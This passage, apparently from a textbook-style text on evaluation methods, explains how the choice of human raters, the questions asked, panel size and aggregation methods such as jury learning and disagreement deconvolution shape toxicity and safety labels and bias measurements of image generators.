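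The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings did best on one test and worst on the other. Each test measures agreement with the people who labelled it, so neither result shows which pool's ratings are better. The benefits also did not carry over from one minority group to another. The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings was better than the control version at separating harmless comments containing "queer" from toxic comments without it, while the one trained on African American ratings was worse than the control.

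More recent work confirms that no group of raters is consistently stricter than another. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did, but rated some other content as less toxic.

Experts can also serve as raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For 350 of these conversations, they compared an expert's label, which five other experts had verified, with the majority verdict of a crowd. The two disagreed on 34 per cent of the conversations: only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30 per cent, and only the crowd did in 4 per cent.

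This 34 per cent is not an error rate for either the experts or the crowd. The experts' labels probably reflect company policy more closely than public opinion, because the experts write the guidelines for safety raters. The two procedures also have different thresholds, since under a majority vote a conversation that troubles 40 per cent of the crowd counts as safe.

Quality checks also affect whose ratings are kept. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 crowd raters, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. That probably removed careless work, but a sincere person who found nothing unsafe would also have given every conversation the same label. The researchers acknowledge that they need better ways to separate honest differences of belief from noise.

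### What question they answer

A researcher can ask raters to report their own reactions, apply a rule, or predict what other people would think. For a joke about wheelchair users, raters asked "Do you find this offensive?" report their reactions, and two people who answer differently can both be right. Raters asked "Does this compare a person to an object?" apply a rule, so if they disagree, someone has made a mistake or the rule is vague. Raters asked "Would most wheelchair users find this offensive?" make a prediction, which the researcher can check by asking wheelchair users.

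Sap and colleagues deliberately asked raters for their reactions and gave no definition of toxicity. In an earlier study of dialect, Sap, Card and colleagues asked raters whether a tweet could offend anyone, which calls for a prediction and is easy to answer "yes" to. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity combines a judgement of rudeness with a prediction that people will leave the discussion.

Training can lead raters to apply a rule instead of reporting their own reactions. The company that recruited raters for Goyal and colleagues gave candidates a screening test with explained answers and required at least 75 per cent accuracy. People who disagreed with the test's answers about what was toxic were less likely to pass, which may have made the three rater pools more alike. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping ambiguous examples about the two minority groups out of the test.

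*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree.

The number of questions also affects how often raters call a conversation unsafe. The raters of the 350 DICES conversations answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2 per cent of the time, independently, would call 28 per cent of entirely safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

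### How many ratings each item needs

Many toxicity datasets have five ratings per comment or fewer. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) used five, and found that raters were unanimous on only 28 per cent of comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic". If 30 per cent of people find a comment toxic, the majority of a random panel of five will rate it toxic 16 per cent of the time. The majority of a panel of 104, the number of raters that Aroyo and colleagues retained, would almost never do so.

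More ratings per item are not always the best use of money. For an average across a model's outputs, with independent ratings, the error variance is:

variance = (variance between items / n) + (variance between raters of the same item / nm)

Here n is the number of outputs and m is the number of ratings for each. Suppose the two variances are 0.04 and 0.10, and the budget covers 10,000 ratings. Rating 10,000 outputs once each gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Rating 100 outputs 100 times each gives 2.0 points, because 100 outputs are too small a sample to represent the model well. But with only one rating per output, we cannot tell whether people disagree about it.

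Comparing groups requires many more raters. The DICES panel had 22 Latino raters, so if half of them call a conversation unsafe, the 95 per cent interval for that group is about 29 to 71 per cent. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 35,164 harm ratings of images generated from 1,000 prompts, from 637 people divided into 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each prompt received about 35 ratings, but only about one from each combination. Such data can reveal a pattern across hundreds of images, but not how young Black women as a group see any one image.

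### Four ways to report the same votes

Suppose 100 people rate a joke about wheelchair users. Of the 20 raters who use wheelchairs, 14 (70 per cent) call it toxic. Of the other 80, 16 (20 per cent) do. A jury is a panel whose make-up someone has chosen. Here it has 12 members, drawn at random from within each group.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not toxic (30 votes to 70) |
| Mean | 0.30 |
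| Score per group | 0.70 for wheelchair users, 0.20 for others |
| Jury of 6 wheelchair users and 6 others | 0.45 on average; about 23% of such juries vote "toxic" |
| Jury of 9 wheelchair users and 3 others | 0.575 on average; about 61% of such juries vote "toxic" |

The majority vote hides the disagreement. The mean shows that some people object but not who they are, since it would also be 0.30 if 30 per cent of each group objected. Scores per group show who objects but do not determine whether to remove the joke. A jury gives a decision, but its average score exceeds one half only when wheelchair users hold more than 60 per cent of the seats. A random panel of five drawn from the same mix of people would include no wheelchair user about a third of the time.

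A classifier's confidence is no substitute for the average human rating. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared a language model's toxicity probabilities with the share of raters who called the same comments toxic. Where the model reported a probability of 0.97, the average share of raters was only 0.49.

None of the methods in the table explains why people disagree. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxicity labels, sorts a sample of disagreements by cause. Some are annotation errors, some are different answers that are all correct, some follow from an earlier disagreement about the same comment, and the rest fit none of these descriptions. The sample is small because the sorting takes so much work, but sorting would prevent someone from treating an annotation error as a minority opinion.

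### Jury learning

Recruiting a jury for every comment would be impractical. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, predict its verdict instead:

1. They start with 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters. Five people have rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4, and each rater has reported characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
2. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's groups and the rater's earlier ratings.
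3. A user, such as a moderator, decides who should fill the seats of a jury, for example six women and six men.
4. The program draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted scores within each, and returns the median of those averages.

The user can also change the jury with the subject, for instance by giving more seats to women when a comment is about women.

Gordon and colleagues had moderators of online communities design juries, and analysed the choices of 16 moderators. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data, and their predicted verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14 per cent of comments. The verdicts came from a different kind of model as well as a different mix of people, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the jury's make-up. A fairer comparison would run the same model with a jury that matched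 the original raters.

The model predicted individual raters' scores better than a standard classifier, with an average error of 0.61 points on the five-point scale compared with 0.90. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, which suggests that the standard classifier represented their views particularly badly.

The jurors are still simulated, and averaging over many juries cancels out errors in predicting a few people's ratings, but not an error that affects every prediction. If a word became a slur after the ratings were collected, for example, the predicted ratings might all fail to reflect the change. A developer could test for this by having real people with the chosen characteristics rate a sample of new comments.

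### Counting stable disagreement

A classifier's measured accuracy changes when evaluators compare its predictions with individual raters' opinions instead of a majority label. But some individual labels are slips, and failing to predict those should not count against a classifier. The disagreement deconvolution, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the answer each rater would give most often if they could judge the same text repeatedly without remembering it.

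The method uses cases in which someone unknowingly or otherwise rated the same comment twice. If people depart from their usual answer with probability p, independently each time, two answers to a yes-or-no question will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For one set of closely contested comments in Jigsaw's data, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, so p is about 0.18. The observed share of "toxic" labels, s, then leads to the share of people who would usually answer "toxic":

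stable share = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

If 60 per cent of the labels on such a comment are "toxic", the stable share is about 65 per cent. Removing slips enlarges the majority but still leaves a substantial minority.

The researchers applied this correction to the test labels, then scored a classifier built with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition on precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags).

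| Measure | Against majority labels | Against stable individual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

Recall falls because many "toxic" answers are about comments that most people consider harmless. Suppose that, out of 1,000 comments, 80 per cent of people find each of 80 comments toxic, and 7 per cent find each of the other 920 toxic. If 100 people judge every comment, they give 6,400 "toxic" answers to the first set and 6,440 to the rest. A classifier that always matches the majority flags only the 80, so it agrees with just under half of the "toxic" answers.

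No classifier could avoid this by making better yes-or-no decisions. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer scored an AUC of only 0.734 on toxicity. On an ordinary image-recognition task, where people mostly agree, the same kind of classifier was 91.1 per cent accurate. The low toxicity figures therefore reflect the limits of giving everyone the same answer as much as any fault in the classifier.

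The exact AUC deserves less weight than the fall in recall. The imaginary classifier answers only yes or no, while AUC favours graded scores, so a classifier that returned the share of people who found each comment toxic would score above 0.734. A different way of estimating slips also raised the AUC to 0.806. On comments that the same people had rated at least three times, the correction closed only 35.5 per cent of the gap between the measured AUC and the AUC for their usual answers. The method also penalises a classifier for giving an answer that a rater would have accepted as a second choice, a problem that also affects the validation of judge models.

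### Comparing sets of images

With pictures of people, an evaluator can avoid deciding which category each face belongs to. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, instead measure which other generated pictures an image resembles. They worked as follows:

1. They combined 17 descriptions of ethnicity (including none) with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person" in prompts for portraits of people at work. Three generators produced 2,040 reference images from these 68 prompts.
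2. A vision-language model turned each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorted the images into 24 regions of similar pictures.
3. The generators then drew people in 146 professions, and the researchers counted how many of these pictures fell into each region.

One region held 40.1 per cent of the profession pictures. Its reference images came mostly from prompts for White men or for White people of unspecified gender. The researchers compared generators by grouping the regions where "woman" was among the two most common gender terms in the prompts. The table shows the percentage of profession pictures in those regions beside the percentage of women in the same jobs in the United States.

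| Professions | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

These results support a comparison between generators. In every kind of profession, DALL·E 2 produced far fewer pictures resembling the generators' pictures of women than the other generators did. The method does not need annotators to label the race or gender of real faces, as they did for FairFace by majority vote, and it can be repeated for any generator that accepts the same prompts.

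The results do not support the claim that 6.0 per cent of the people DALL·E 2 depicted in the middle group were women. Some pictures of women fall into other regions, and the largest region in the "woman" group also contains many pictures from prompts for non-binary people. Comparing these figures with workforce statistics means assigning categories again, to regions instead of faces. The vision-language model may also group pictures by clothing or setting.

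Stereotypes in the reference images cause a further problem. Luccioni and colleagues found that the generators often drew Native Americans in traditional headdresses. A picture of a Native American accountant in a suit could therefore fall in the same region as pictures of White office workers, and the method would count only the stereotyped depictions as Native American.

Another of their tools needs no reference images. It lines up all the faces generated for a profession and averages them. The sharper the average, the more alike the faces are likely to be. This can show that a generator draws much the same chief executive every time, but not which kinds of people it leaves out.

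### Asking the people depicted

In a community study, a researcher shows people generated images of their own group and asks what is wrong with the images, usually in interviews or small discussions. Nobody has to classify a face, because the participants describe themselves and the prompt specifies who each image should show.

Wheelchair users looking at pictures of "a wheelchair user at work" might point out that the chairs are the kind hospitals use to move patients, or that everyone is sitting alone by a window and nobody is working. A classifier would not detect either fault unless someone had defined it beforehand. The participants can also explain why a detail matters, which they could not do with a rating from 1 to 5.

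Such a study can show that a fault exists and matters to some of the people concerned, but not how common it is in the generator's output or how many members of the group would object. It can also miss faults. If one member in ten would notice a particular problem, a group of 12 randomly chosen members has a 28 per cent chance of including nobody who would notice it.

A researcher can follow up the interviews by turning a complaint into a written definition, such as "the chair has no wheels that the user can push". Raters can then count how often it applies in a random sample of images, and a larger panel of wheelchair users can say how much it bothers them. To compare two generators, the researcher has to show images from both without saying which generator made each one.

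### Cost and harm to raters

Large panels take a lot of rater time. The median DICES rater took two minutes per conversation, so 104 ratings for each of 350 conversations amount to about 1,200 hours of work. RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, would require 2.5 million ratings to label each continuation once. To reduce this work, developers can have people rate a random sample and combine those labels with a classifier's.

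Evaluators can also add raters where disagreement is likely. *Venire* (2024), a system for online moderators, predicts which cases will divide people and sends those to a panel. Its predictions of disagreement on a toxicity dataset were 73 per cent accurate with the raters' identities as input and 70 per cent accurate without them. It would miss some contested cases, so a random sample of the cases it does not select should also go to a panel.

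Paying raters from targeted groups does not remove the harm of reading abuse, which hurts them most. Goyal and colleagues told raters why they had recruited them, offered a chatroom for support and kept their identities from the research team. They also limited comments with a Perspective score above 0.6 to 30 per cent of the total, but Perspective misses some veiled hatred, so this protection was incomplete. Researchers can reduce the burden further by setting a daily limit and letting raters skip any text. Recording the skips is useful because the skipped texts may be the worst ones.

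### Does identity predict opinion?

Giving each group one seat on a panel can mean treating each rater as a spokesperson for the whole group. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns against inferring a person's judgement from group averages and finds that the effect of identity depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found a strong demographic signal in a large toxicity dataset but a weak one in DICES, although agreement between raters was similarly low in both.

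In jury learning, knowing a rater's groups reduced the average prediction error from 0.90 to 0.81, and adding information about the individual reduced it to 0.61. Group membership alone therefore provided less than a third of the improvement. Sap and colleagues similarly found that raters' beliefs predicted their ratings of prejudiced posts much better than their race did.

This weakens the case for using identity to predict what someone will say, but researchers still have reason to include affected people. Wheelchair users, for example, may have relevant experience even if they disagree with one another, and researchers cannot learn whether their views differ if the panel leaves them out. Researchers can recruit several people from each group, report the average and the spread of ratings within each group, and measure relevant beliefs directly.

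### Choosing the raters is a normative decision

Statistics can show how a verdict changes with the panel, but they can't settle which panel should decide. A platform might choose its own users, the general public, experts or the people a comment targets, and each choice gives some people more say than others. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers should make this choice openly. If developers avoid it, the decision falls to whoever happened to label the data. In Gordon and colleagues' dataset, the average panel was 74 per cent White.

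Even if a company discloses its choice of jury, it could have tried many and reported the one that made its chatbot look safest. Fixing the jury's make-up in advance and reporting the alternatives would guard against this, as the same steps do against picking a convenient judge model.

Jury learning can also calculate the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. For the wheelchair joke, a jury of six wheelchair users and six others averages 0.45. Giving two more seats to wheelchair users raises the average to 0.53, enough to reverse the verdict.
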